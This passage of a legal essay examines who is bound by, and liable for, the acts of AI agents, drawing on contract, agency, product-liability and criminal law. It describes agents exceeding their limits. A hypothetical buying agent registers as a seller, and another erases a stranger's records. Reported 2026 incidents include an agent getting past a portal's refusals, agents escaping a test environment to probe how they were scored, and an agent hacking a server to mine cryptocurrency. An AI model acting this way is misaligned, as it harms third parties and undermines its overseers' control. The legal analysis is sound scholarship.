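Section 10 gives some relief to a person who makes an error when dealing with someone else's program, if the program offered no chance to correct it. Suppose the café that wanted 100 crates of cups had ordered 1,000 because its manager typed an extra zero. The manager might be able to cancel, provided he reported the error promptly and had not used the cups. This relief is not available if the café's own agent added the zero, because no person made the error.

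The UN's trade law commission, UNCITRAL, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. It binds nobody until a state enacts it. The text that UNCITRAL (2025) published covers any computer system that can act without a person having to review or intervene, including systems whose output nobody can predict in a particular case. Article 7 attributes their actions in two steps:

1. If the parties to a contract have agreed on a procedure for attribution, that procedure applies. The rules of a marketplace that both have joined can contain one.
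2. Otherwise, the action belongs to the person who uses the system for that purpose.

When one firm runs an agent for another, it is not always obvious which firm is the user. The guide to the Model Law lists factors such as who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited from the action. In the glove case, most of these factors suggest that the clinic is the user.

An unexpected outcome alone is not a reason to deny attribution. The drafters regarded automated systems as tools with no will of their own, so they avoided the words "autonomous" and "decision", which might suggest otherwise. They also separated attribution from liability, so other law determines the legal consequences once an action is attributed to someone.

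A party can still escape some surprises under article 8, which states may include or omit. It prevents the other party from relying on an automated action if two conditions hold:

- the party to whom the law attributes the action could not reasonably have expected it;
- the other party knew, or should have known, that the first party did not expect it.

If the glove agent had offered its boxes at 14 cents instead of $14, the second clinic should have suspected an error, and the first clinic could probably refuse to deliver. The café might also use article 8 if its supplier knew that the café had never ordered more than 100 crates. Article 8 requires both conditions, so an owner whose agent makes a strange but plausible offer is still bound by it.

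### A trade at 250 times the market price

When two programs make a contract with no person involved at the time, it is hard to establish what either party knew. The Singapore Court of Appeal dealt with this problem in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and was also its main market maker. B2C2, another market maker, used a program that calculated its prices from the orders already on the exchange. B2C2's director, Maxime Boonen, had set a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, another cryptocurrency, when the going rate was about 0.04 bitcoin. The fallback let the program keep running if it found too few orders.

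On 13 April 2017 the exchange Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to make the matching changes to its quoting program, which could no longer read prices elsewhere and stopped placing orders. By 19 April few orders were left. Quoine's software then flagged two customers who traded with borrowed ether as possibly unable to repay it, and automatically bought ether for them at the best available price, which was soon B2C2's fallback price. In 13 trades B2C2 sold about 309 ether for 3,093 bitcoin. At the usual rate, it would have received about 12. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

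Quoine's terms of use described a filled order as irreversible. Quoine's main defence was that the customers had mistakenly believed they were buying at close to the market price. Under Singapore's common law, a mistake by one party makes a contract void only if it concerns a term of the contract and the other party actually knew of the mistake. A more flexible rule from equity, another branch of law, can apply if the other party merely ought to have known, but that party must also have behaved unconscionably.

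Nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades until they were over. The majority of the court therefore examined what the programmer, Boonen, knew from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place. They asked whether he had set the price knowing, or having reason to know, that only a mistaken party would accept it, and whether he meant to take advantage of that. The majority accepted the trial judge's finding that Boonen mainly wanted to keep the program running and protect B2C2 from unexpected events, and that he had not thought through how such trades might happen. They also held that the customers had been mistaken about how the exchange would work, which was not a term of their contracts with B2C2. B2C2 won its claim for breach of contract, but the court rejected its claim that Quoine had held the bitcoin on trust.

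One judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented because he thought any human would have seen that something had gone badly wrong. He noted that B2C2 itself wrote to Quoine at 6.15 the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". The majority found it artificial to imagine a human reviewing the trades, since the parties had chosen to trade through programs and had not bargained for a right to review the results.

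That answer is fair between professional traders who had accepted that filled orders were irreversible. But it gives an advantage to a firm that doesn't watch its program, because staff who were awake might have noticed the error and lost the firm its windfall. The majority partly dealt with this by counting anything the person running the program learned before the contract was made, but not what that person would have noticed by looking.

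Article 8 of the Model Law might lead to Mance's conclusion, since a price 250 times too high is good evidence that the buyer did not expect it. However, article 8 does not apply if the parties have agreed otherwise, and a court might treat the exchange's rule on filled orders as such an agreement.

The majority's method also depends on B2C2's program being deterministic, which means it always gave the same output for the same input. Boonen had chosen the fallback price, so a court could ask him why. Nobody chose the glove agent's price of $14, and its designers, who work for other firms, could not say what they had intended for a sale they never imagined. UNCITRAL's drafters considered a similar rule that would let a court infer a user's state of mind from the design of a system and the circumstances of its use, but left the matter to judges. For an agent that runs on a language model, the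 knowledge of the person running it is probably more useful evidence than the programmer's. A manager who sees that the clinic's agent keeps winning bargains from other people's typing errors, and leaves it running, knows enough for a court to treat the clinic as knowing about the mistakes.

### The airline and its chatbot

The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) concerned a much smaller sum and a program that only gave advice. Jake Moffatt booked a flight in November 2022 after his grandmother died. The chatbot on Air Canada's website suggested that he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare afterwards. According to Lerners, a Canadian law firm, the chatbot's answer set a deadline of 90 days after the ticket was issued and linked to a page that ruled out such late applications. Moffatt did not open the page, and the airline refused the refund.

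Air Canada argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions (Law360's *Court rejects Air Canada's remarkable denial of liability*). The tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia, rejected this. It held that the airline owed the chatbot's users a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Mondaq's *Airline ordered to compensate a BC man* gives the damages as $650.88, roughly the difference between the two fares. The link was no defence, because customers cannot be expected to check one part of a website against another, as Business Law Today explains. The airline also relied on its contract terms, but that defence failed because it had not produced them, according to the finding quoted by a participant in a 2024 email discussion of the case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*.

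The tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate Moffatt for negligent misrepresentation, meaning a careless statement by its chatbot. It did not need to find that the chatbot had made a contract. The difference between misrepresentation and contract would matter to a passenger who would have bought the full-price ticket anyway. Such a passenger loses nothing by relying on the bad advice, but could still enforce a contractual promise of a refund. The decision comes from a tribunal for small disputes, so its value to other courts lies mainly in its reasoning.

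The case is useful in one respect to anyone who deals with an agent, because it shows that a firm cannot easily disown what its program tells customers. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit also called Perplexity's shopping assistant a tool, but it was deciding who had accessed Amazon's computers, and the question of who is bound by a purchase did not arise.

### What agency law would add

The second picture comes from agency law, the rules for people who act on behalf of others. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, begin with the definition in the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary of American law that the American Law Institute published in 2006. In that definition a principal agrees that another person shall have power to affect the principal's legal relations, subject to the principal's control. An agent's act can bind the principal in three main ways:

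- **Actual authority**: the agent reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants the act.
- **Apparent authority**: the other party reasonably believes that the agent has authority, and this belief comes from something the principal said or did.
- **Ratification**: the agent had no authority, but the principal later accepts the act.

Apparent authority protects people who cannot see an agent's instructions. A firm might cut its procurement agent's limit from $20,000 to $10,000 an hour before the agent places a $15,000 order. If the firm had told the supplier about the old limit but not the new one, it must honour the order. The supplier's belief in the agent's authority would be much harder to defend if the supplier had received notice of the new limit or could easily have checked it in a signed mandate.

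Ratification gives an owner some choice after an agent has acted. Desai and Riedl mention a company head whose software quoted customers the wrong prices, and who honoured them. Under the first picture, he may have been keeping contracts that already bound him. Under the second, if the software had no actual or apparent authority to quote those prices, he could have refused to honour them, and honouring them was ratification. An owner might abuse this choice by keeping an agent's good bargains and disowning its bad ones. The law limits this by requiring the owner to accept or reject a transaction as a whole, and an owner who knowingly keeps the proceeds has usually accepted it.

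Comparing a software agent to an employee works badly when the agent claims authority it does not have. A human agent must usually compensate the other party for the resulting loss, but a program has no money to do so. If a court releases the owner because the program had no authority, the other party may have nobody to claim from. This is a good reason to interpret apparent authority generously when the agent is software, or to make the firm that provides the agent liable for the agent's claims of authority.

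### The tallow brokers

Agents must be loyal to their principals as well as keep within their authority. In *Robinson v Mollett* (1875), Robinson, a Liverpool merchant, engaged London brokers to buy tallow for him. He did not know that London tallow brokers customarily bought large lots in their own names and then supplied each client from the lot. When the brokers tried to supply him this way, he refused the tallow, and they sued him for the loss.

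The House of Lords decided for Robinson. A trade custom could regulate how the brokers carried out his order, but it could not allow brokers he had employed to buy for him to sell to him on their own account without his knowledge. The client need not prove that the price was bad, because the rule is meant to spare him from relying on someone with a reason to overcharge him.

Under the modern American rule, set out in section 8.03 of the Restatement, an agent must not deal with its principal as an adverse party, or on behalf of one, in a transaction connected with the agency. The principal can consent, but the agent must first disclose the facts that matter.

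This is the closest legal counterpart to a switch from buyer to seller, but it does not match the glove case exactly, because the glove agent sold to a stranger and the proceeds went to its own clinic. The agent would have done what the tallow brokers did if it had bought 100 boxes at $8 each for the firm that runs it, then sold them to the clinic at $10 each. The clinic would have received all its gloves within its price limit and would not have noticed the extra $200 it paid.

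In version A, the clinic complains that its agent exceeded its instructions, which is a matter of authority. In version B, the duty of loyalty does not protect the second clinic, because the agent does not owe that duty to it. A loyal agent might even resell at a profit for its own clinic's benefit, if its instructions allowed it.

### Who can owe a duty of loyalty

An obvious objection to the second view is that software cannot owe duties. The Restatement requires an agent to be a person, and UNCITRAL denies that automated systems have legal personality. A court can order a disloyal broker to hand over a secret profit, but a program has no property to hand over.

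Desai and Riedl largely accept this. They use agency law as a list of harms to avoid and goals to meet, and ask how engineers can build agents accordingly. For example, engineers can prevent an agent from selling by leaving the sell command out of the APIs, the interfaces programs use to send requests to one another. They find that current computer science does not address loyalty and conflicts of interest, and want developers to include both when training models to follow human values.

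Such training could prevent many disloyal acts, but when it fails, the clinic has a claim only if someone owes it a duty of loyalty. The firm that runs the agent is the natural candidate, since it can make promises, change the agent and pay damages. UNCITRAL's rules allow for this. Article 7 does not displace agency law, and according to the guide, the person who uses a system may be doing so on behalf of someone else. A purchasing service could therefore use the program as its tool and act as the clinic's agent itself. The clinic would be bound within the service's authority, and the service would owe it loyalty, as a firm of human brokers would.

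This solution suits a service that runs the agent and controls its settings. It is much less convincing for a firm that only sells copies of the software. Such a firm is like a telephone maker, which does not owe loyalty to everyone who orders goods with its phones. Providers may also exclude such duties in their standard terms. A clinic with a lawyer can negotiate those terms, but most consumers cannot, so the duty may need to be one that standard terms cannot remove.

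### Digital assistants in consumer contracts

The European Law Institute, an independent body that drafts proposals for legal reform, adopted *Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants for Consumer Contracts* in 2025. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains terms that businesses could put into their contracts. The institute had not yet approved this working draft of May 2026, and neither text is legislation. The draft describes the consumer rules and UNCITRAL's Model Law as attempts to make automated contracting more certain.

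Separate treatment makes sense because existing EU consumer law assumes a human buyer. A web shop's order button must make clear that clicking it creates an obligation to pay; otherwise the consumer is not bound. A digital assistant may send the order without showing its user the button. If the assistant is treated as a tool, its click counts as the consumer's, even if the consumer never saw the warning that was meant to make them think again.

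Consumers in the EU can also withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason. This lets them undo many of an assistant's mistakes, such as ordering the wrong kettle, whether or not the law attributes the assistant's actions to them. The right does not cover hotel bookings for fixed dates, so a consumer whose assistant books the wrong weekend may be unable to cancel. Business buyers have no such general right.

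### Is the clinic bound?

The answers for the glove case depend on the picture, assuming that the agent opened its seller's account without the clinic's help:

| Transaction | Agent as a tool | Agent as something like an employee |
|---|---|---|
| A: purchase of 100 boxes | Bound | Bound, by actual authority |
| A: sale of 60 boxes | Bound | Probably not bound unless it accepts the sale |
| B: purchase of 160 boxes | Bound | Probably bound, by apparent authority |
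| B: sale of 60 boxes | Bound | Probably not bound at first, but likely to accept the sale |

In version A, the first clinic told the agent to buy gloves and at least implied that it should never sell them, so the agent had no actual authority to make the sale. The second clinic may have believed that the agent could sell, but an agent cannot create apparent authority just by claiming it, and this agent registered as a seller on its own. If the first clinic had given it a seller's login, the second clinic would have a much better case. Without one, the first clinic could keep its gloves and return the $840.

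Under the tool picture, the clinic must deliver. Article 8 would not help it, because other gloves cost $15 and an offer at $14 would not make a buyer suspicious. Breaking the contract would not help either. If the first clinic keeps the 60 boxes, the second has to pay $15 a box elsewhere and can claim the extra $1 a box, so the first clinic loses $60 either way.

Treating the agent as a tool seems fairer to outsiders in this sale. The second clinic could not have discovered the agent's instructions, whereas the first clinic chose the agent and could have asked for one that only buys. This argument is weaker if no such agent was available.

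The purchase of 160 boxes in version B is an easier case. The clinic let the agent shop for gloves in its name, the price was within its limit, and an order for 160 boxes would not seem odd to a supplier. A private instruction to stop at 100 does not affect a supplier who had no reason to know of it. An order for 16,000 boxes would be different, because a supplier who knew the size of the clinic ought to have checked.

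The clinic would probably accept the sale in version B, since it makes $360. If it keeps the money, it can no longer argue that it never bought the extra boxes, because it had to own them to sell them. The second clinic could not object that the agent lacked authority, since it received the gloves it agreed to buy. Its real complaint is about the price, and contract law does not normally release a buyer because the seller paid less for the goods, in this case $8 that morning.

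## Legal responsibility for the damage an agent causes

Contract law mainly helps people who have dealt with an agent's owner, but an agent can also harm people who never agreed to anything. Suppose the clinic's purchasing agent, while comparing stocks of gloves, enters the ordering system of a small supplier the clinic has never bought from and erases the supplier's order book, which costs the supplier $20,000 to rebuild. The supplier could claim this money from the clinic, the firms that built the agent or the marketplace where the agent found it.

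### Four forms of liability

Negligence is liability for harm that results from carelessness. Strict liability applies even to careful people, usually because they keep something dangerous or do something dangerous. Vicarious liability makes one party, typically an employer, pay for a wrong that somebody else committed while working for it. Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for the harm that a defective product causes, and it is often strict. The supplier would have to prove different things against each party:

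| | Owner | Designer | Platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | It set up or supervised the agent carelessly, which caused the loss | It built or tested the agent carelessly, or gave poor warnings, which caused the loss | It had a duty to protect the supplier from visiting agents, and its carelessness caused the loss |
| Strict liability | A law makes whoever keeps such an agent liable | A law makes whoever releases such an agent liable | A law makes whoever admits such an agent liable |
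| Vicarious liability | One of its employees committed a wrong at work | The same | The same |
| Product liability | Usually no claim, unless it made or substantially changed the agent | The agent was defective and caused damage of a kind that the law covers | It made the agent, or sold it in a way that makes sellers liable |

Vicarious liability is a poor fit because it requires a wrong by a person, and the law does not regard a program as a person. The supplier would have to find a careless employee at the clinic, and there may not be one if the agent worked alone. Some legal writers want courts to treat software agents like human agents. The supplier could then compare the agent with a human buyer, who would certainly be at fault for erasing a stranger's records. Desai and Riedl, who use agency law only as a guide for engineers, oppose this approach.

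*The AI Criminal Mastermind* suggests adapting Britain's Animals Act 1971 to impose strict liability for harm caused by agents. The Act can make the keeper of a dangerous species, or of an animal with a known dangerous habit, liable even if the keeper was not careless. The paper concedes that an owner might escape liability if the agent had never misbehaved before. But an agent, unlike a dog, can have copies, so if one erases an order book, that reveals a danger in all of them, including those that have not yet misbehaved.

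### What the supplier must prove about carelessness

The first systematic treatment of these questions was probably *Liability for Autonomous Agent Design* (Heckman and Wobbrock, 1999), a paper from Stanford that surveys American law for people who build agents. It expands Heckman and Wobbrock's 1998 conference paper. In one of its scenarios, a consultant's agent damages a client's computer system and the consultant blames the agent's developers.

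They explain that an injured party must show that the designer failed to take reasonable care, that this failure caused the harm and that the harm is of a kind for which the law makes the designer responsible. The designer must also have no recognised defence. One common test of reasonable care compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it would probably prevent. Leaving the precaution out is careless if

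cost of the precaution < probability of the harm × size of the harm

Suppose that each year one agent in 1,000 erases somebody's records, at an average cost of $20,000. The expected harm from one clinic's agent is $20 a year, so the clinic's manager is hardly careless for not reading the agent's log every evening. A designer with 2,000 such customers can expect $40,000 of harm a year. If it could have spent $5,000 to make the agent ask before deleting anything, it was careless not to.

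*The AI Criminal Mastermind* warns that developers may argue that agents are useful enough to outweigh even large risks. That argument would misapply the test, which weighs the risk against the burden of taking the missing precaution. The agent would have been almost as useful to the clinic if it had asked before deleting records.

Foreseeability is harder to prove. A designer is responsible only for kinds of harm that it could reasonably have foreseen, although it need not have foreseen their extent. In Heckman and Wobbrock's example, an error makes a sleeping laptop beep loudly, and the noise sets off an avalanche in the Alps. An autonomous agent chooses steps that nobody listed in advance, so foreseeability depends largely on how generally the court describes the harm. Few people would have foreseen that an agent comparing glove stocks would erase a stranger's order book, but many would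 have foreseen that an agent able to change data might damage some. The more general description seems fairer, because a designer can guard against damage to data without knowing how it will happen.

The supplier must also prove that the loss would not have happened without the carelessness. An expert can test this by adding the missing safeguard and running the agent again, but an agent that runs on a language model may behave differently each time. Suppose the agent erases the order book in all ten trials without a warning in its instructions, and in four out of ten with one. The warning would then probably have prevented the loss, which is normally enough in a civil case. If the agent still erases the order book in seven out of ten trials with the warning, the claim fails, however careless it was to omit the warning. Nobody can run these trials if the developer has withdrawn the model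 or the agent kept no record of what it had read.

A designer can also argue that the supplier was partly at fault, for instance because it let any visitor change its records. If a court finds the supplier 60 per cent at fault, the supplier would still recover 40 per cent of its loss, or $8,000, in some American states. In others it would recover nothing, because they bar claimants whose fault exceeds a set limit or, in a very few states, claimants with any fault at all.

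The second clinic in the glove case would have an even harder time, since it lost only money. Most American states do not allow strict product liability claims for purely economic losses, according to Heckman and Wobbrock, and courts often limit negligence claims similarly. The passenger who won his case against Air Canada had also lost only money, but the airline owed customers a duty of care over what its chatbot told them. The glove agent's owner had no duty to offer the second clinic a low price.

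### Software as a product in Europe

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces rules from 1985. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. The directive covers only products placed on the market or put into service after that date, according to a European Parliament summary.

Heckman and Wobbrock thought that a mass-market agent would probably count as a product under American law, but that a custom-built agent, or one used to deliver a service, might not. The European directive settles most of this question for the EU by treating software as a product, whether it runs on the buyer's computer or in the cloud, and its developer as a manufacturer. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it commercially, but a firm that builds such software into a commercial product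 can be liable for its defects.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. An agent whose only fault is buying the wrong gloves is therefore not defective in this sense, though it is a bad product. Manufacturers cannot avoid liability by excluding it in a contract or by listing every conceivable danger in a warning.

Manufacturers could traditionally defend themselves by showing that a product had no defect when they sold it. The directive restricts this defence for software. A manufacturer remains liable for defects that arise later from updates, connected services or machine learning under its control, and it is treated as having control for as long as it can supply updates. If a builder switches its agent to a new model that makes it erase people's files, the builder cannot escape liability by proving that the agent was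 safe before the switch. If the model itself was defective, the victim can claim the whole loss from either the builder or the model's developer.

A manufacturer is also liable if it fails to supply security updates that would have prevented the damage, but not if the product's owner failed to install them. Learning can change an agent substantially enough that the law treats it as a new product, with a new ten-year period for claims.

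Heckman and Wobbrock suggested that an agent's ability to adapt might excuse its designer from negligence, since nobody could foresee every adaptation. Under European product liability law, however, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this behaviour causes. It can escape liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge accessible while the product was under its control. Since control can last for years, a designer cannot rely on what was known when it sold the agent. Member states may remove this defence for certain types of product.

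In another of Heckman and Wobbrock's scenarios, a hacker tricks an agent into deleting its user's files, and the user considers suing the agent's maker as well as the hacker. Under the directive, the hacker's involvement does not reduce the maker's liability if the agent was less secure than people are entitled to expect. The same reasoning could help someone whose agent obeyed a command that a stranger hid on a web page.

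The rules on evidence may matter most to claimants. They still have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between the two, but courts can help them in several ways:

- Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, which may include compiling new documents and presenting technical data in an understandable form.
- If the manufacturer does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It does the same if the product breaches mandatory safety rules, for example by lacking a log that the law requires.
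- If proof is still excessively difficult because the technology is complex, claimants need to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. They do not have to explain how the AI system works inside.

The manufacturer can contest these presumptions, so it does not automatically lose because its agent is complicated.

These rules would help neither the supplier nor the clinics, however, because only natural persons can claim. They can claim for death, injury, damage to property they do not use exclusively for work, and the loss of data they do not use professionally. Someone whose agent erased the family photographs could claim the cost of recovering them, unless there was a free backup. The owner whose email setup was wrecked by an agent in *Agents of Chaos* probably could not claim for loss of data, because the provider still had the messages.

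The directive covers some platforms, but mainly as sellers. An app store could be liable for a defective agent if it gave customers the impression that the agent was its own, and then did not promptly identify a responsible firm in the EU. The glove marketplace did not sell the agent that traded there, so this rule does not apply to it.

A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, might have helped businesses such as the supplier by making it easier to prove fault and causation in claims about AI systems. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025, so these businesses are left with each country's ordinary liability rules.

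### "The agent did it" in California

Heckman and Wobbrock expected users to be tempted by the defence "but my agent did it". They pointed out that similar defences had failed for conventional computers, and thought this one would not work for agents. This prediction has held up well. Air Canada used a version of the defence and lost in 2024, and California's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) now bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The rule took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts, which calls it "narrow but targeted".

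The rule is narrow because it removes a defence without creating strict liability. When the California Senate Judiciary Committee considered the bill, it summarised existing state law as holding people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. The supplier would still have to prove that somebody was careless. The rule also may not affect the marketplace, which did not develop, modify or use the clinic's agent.

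Defendants may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. A designer that cannot argue that the agent acted by itself can therefore argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do, which is often much the same argument. But the designer then has to discuss what it tested and what it knew, and the supplier is most likely to find evidence of carelessness there.

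Heckman and Wobbrock also predicted that agents' autonomy might implicate designers more often than users. This prediction has less support so far. The airline that used the chatbot had to pay the passenger, and California's rule treats developers and users alike.

### Crimes that nobody intended

Serious offences usually require a guilty state of mind as well as a forbidden act. If the clinic's manager had erased the order book personally, a prosecutor would ask what the manager intended. But the agent erased it, and the law does not recognise the agent as having a mind. The manager had only asked for gloves, and the designer had never heard of the supplier.

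*The AI Criminal Mastermind*, which mainly discusses UK law, examines five scenarios in which an agent commits or organises a crime. In each, it considers whether the user, the agent, the developer and any people the agent hires are guilty. Of the 20 outcomes, it counts one as clearly guilty, ten as dependent on matters such as knowledge or negligence, and nine as not guilty. Five of those nine are the agent itself, which the law cannot convict, so the count somewhat exaggerates the gap in responsibility. But if an agent exceeds a lawful instruction, as the clinic's did, there may be no guilty party.

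Responsibility is clearest when someone deliberately uses an agent to commit a crime. English law has long held people responsible for crimes they commit through an innocent person. In one old case, a man gave a poisoned apple to his wife, who didn't know it was poisoned and passed it to their child. The child died, and the court convicted the husband of murder. A user who tells an agent to destroy a rival's records is similarly guilty, even without knowing how the agent will do it.

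Liability is less clear if the agent commits a more serious crime than its user wanted. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* relies on older cases in which a person was liable for an accomplice's further crime if they foresaw it as possible. The UK Supreme Court abandoned that rule in *R v Jogee* (2016), and foresight is now only evidence of intent. The gap in liability is therefore a little wider than the paper suggests.

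Recklessness covers people who know of a risk and unreasonably take it. A clinic could be reckless if it lets its agent delete files after three warnings that the agent erases other people's records, even if the clinic hoped no harm would follow. The paper predicts that users will have fewer excuses as the dangers of agents become common knowledge.

Recklessness is harder to prove against a large developer, because the people who know about a risk may not be those who decide to release the agent. English courts have traditionally looked for a guilty mind among a company's most senior people. The paper prefers an Australian approach called systems intentionality, which infers a company's state of mind from its systems, policies and practices. A developer that released agents without any process for testing them might count as reckless even if no single manager knew enough to be reckless. The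 paper accepts that this would require changes to civil and criminal law.

The paper also proposes strict liability offences for developers whose agents create risks to society as a whole, much as chemical firms can be guilty of pollution without intending it. Prosecutors would not have to prove intent, and developers would have a reason to be cautious. But the paper acknowledges that researchers have tried for years, without success, to stop users from bypassing safeguards. It seems unfair to convict a firm for a failure that no firm can prevent. It would be fairer to make it an offence to release an agent without running specified tests, because every developer could comply.

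### Agents that entered other people's systems

Several incidents in 2026 tested these rules. On 18 June an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that OpenAI had asked the agent to research public spending on medicine as part of an internal evaluation. When the portal refused some of its requests, the agent got around the restrictions. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent saw aggregate statistics and internal file names, and that OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patient records. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) says this may be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

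In July, OpenAI admitted that its agents had left an isolated test environment and breached systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*). METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test scored them.

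OpenAI both designed and owned the agents, so it could not blame a careless customer or a faulty supplier. It acknowledged its agents' involvement, which is not the same as accepting legal liability, and said of the Australian case that its models "took actions we did not intend". That statement would be no defence in a Californian civil case if it meant only that the agents had acted autonomously, but it could be an important defence in a criminal case, because OpenAI was denying intent.

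A negligence claim would have to show that the breaches were foreseeable. There had been at least one warning. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* mentions an agent at the Chinese company Alibaba that, without being asked, hacked a server during training to mine cryptocurrency. A precaution had also been suggested in 1999, when Heckman and Wobbrock proposed that an agent that reaches a protected site should refer back to its user, who can let it continue if authorised to do so. An agent built this way would have reported the portal's refusal to a person at OpenAI. The delay seems a minor drawback in a test on other people's websites.

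Australia might still have little to claim. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor". The government could ask OpenAI for the cost of its investigation, but would have trouble charging the company for moving the portal's data to a newer platform, because the old system was already out of date. Europe's product liability rules would not help either victim even if they applied, because neither is a natural person.

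The victims' own security may also affect the result. In *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, Burgess (2026) argues from a theory of cooperation between independent agents that whoever receives a request is responsible for accepting it, though an agent's owner is still ultimately responsible for the agent. Applied strictly, his principle would make the portal responsible for letting the agent in, which goes too far when the portal had refused and the agent got past the refusal. Weak security is a better reason to reduce damages than to deny them. Anthony Albanese, the Australian prime minister, said the investigation would examine why government systems had not detected the breach.

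Criminal liability is more doubtful, because treating an agent's act as its owner's does not by itself prove that the owner intended it. Heckman and Wobbrock warned that many American states prohibited unauthorised access whether it was "malicious or benign", so users might be accountable for where their agents went. But even a well-meaning intruder intends to enter, and nothing OpenAI has said suggests that anyone there intended its agent to enter the portal's restricted files. The Perplexity ruling does not settle this question, because the user in that case wanted the assistant to visit Amazon.

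Recklessness would depend on what OpenAI's staff knew when they started each test. The Medicare breach came before the one at Hugging Face, but OpenAI discovered it only on 11 August, during a review that followed the July attack. A prosecutor would therefore need evidence of earlier warnings. If OpenAI ran a similar test in September without better safeguards, it could hardly claim that it didn't know the risk.

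The Australian government set up a taskforce to review the breach and consider whether anyone had committed an offence. Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026) reports that the inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges. According to ITPro, the government would also decide whether to refer the matter to the police and whether existing law was "fit for purpose". In the United States, Axios reported in September that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an investigation into OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. As of late September, Australia was still investigating and had not announced any charge or penalty.

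A duty to report breaches quickly would avoid most of the difficulty about intent. OpenAI told the Australian government about the breach on 10 September, 84 days after it happened, in an email to a public mailbox. OpenAI took 54 days to discover the breach. People at the company then knew about it for 30 days before telling the government, a delay the company attributed to "validating and investigating the facts". The delay may not have been OpenAI's alone, since Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that reveal delays in Canberra too. But a court can judge whether 30 days was too long by asking what people knew and decided, without having to find intent behind the agent's actions.

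## Economic responsibility and who ends up paying

The erased order book caused a $20,000 loss. A court can move that loss from the supplier to the designer but cannot undo it, and legal fees add to it. Economists therefore ask how moving the loss will affect what each party does in future. A designer that has to pay may make its agents ask for confirmation before deleting anything, while a supplier that gets nothing may keep better backups. On this view, the party that can most easily prevent a repeat may be the right one to pay, even if it did nothing blameworthy.

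### The cheapest cost avoider

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should minimise the total cost of accidents and of avoiding them. He proposed placing a loss on the cheapest cost avoider, the party that could have prevented it at the lowest cost. *Delegation Rights* (2026) applies a similar principle to agents on online platforms. It would make the agent's provider responsible for actions outside the owner's instructions and for missing logs, and the platform responsible for careless security and for arbitrarily turning away certified agents.

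Preventing an accident can cost more than the harm it would avoid. The Hand formula, a legal test of carelessness, allows for this by weighing a precaution's cost against the expected harm it would prevent. It is named after the American judge Learned Hand, who stated it in 1947 in a case about an unattended barge that broke loose in New York harbour and sank. *Operational Agency* (2026) applies the formula to AI developers, whose precautions might include content filters and human oversight.

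In an invented example, an agent has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing a stranger a loss of $1,000,000, so the expected loss is $10,000 a year. Any one of three parties could prevent the loss completely. The owner could pay someone $12,000 to check the agent's actions, the platform could screen them for $6,000, or the designer could build a check into the agent for $4,000.

| Who is liable | What that party does | Precautions plus expected harm |
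|---|---|---|
| Owner | Nothing, because $12,000 is more than $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Platform | Screens the agent's actions | $6,000 |
| Designer | Builds in the check | $4,000 |

Liability belongs with the designer. The Hand formula alone is not enough to show this, because if neither the designer nor the platform acted, both would be negligent under the formula, even though one precaution is enough.

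The owner's high cost is realistic. Stocker and Lehr (2025) point out in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI* that the people who use agents seldom build them, and that commercial models usually give users little power to change them. Owners may not know whose interests an agent is serving. However, if the designer supplies a buyer-only setting, the owner can prevent unwanted sales with one click and becomes the cheapest cost avoider for that risk.

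If the law made the owner liable, the owner could still pay the designer to build in the check, and any price between $4,000 and $10,000 would leave both better off. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that parties who can bargain without cost will reach the efficient result no matter who is liable. But if 2,000 clinics use the agent, each has a reason to wait for another to pay, so it matters whom the law makes liable.

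Responsibility can also depend on who supplies the agent. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, distinguish agents that users bring from "bowling-shoe" agents, which the platform provides. A platform that provides the agent controls both the $6,000 precaution and the $4,000 one, so it can choose the cheaper. Shahidi and colleagues note that platforms face less liability when users bring their own agents. They also say it is still contested whether to hold careless users liable or hold firms strictly liable.

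A liable party does not always bear the cost in the end. If the designer raises its price to recover its $4,000 from 2,000 clinics, each clinic pays $2 more a year. If competition prevents the increase, the designer's shareholders pay.

### When the designer cannot pay

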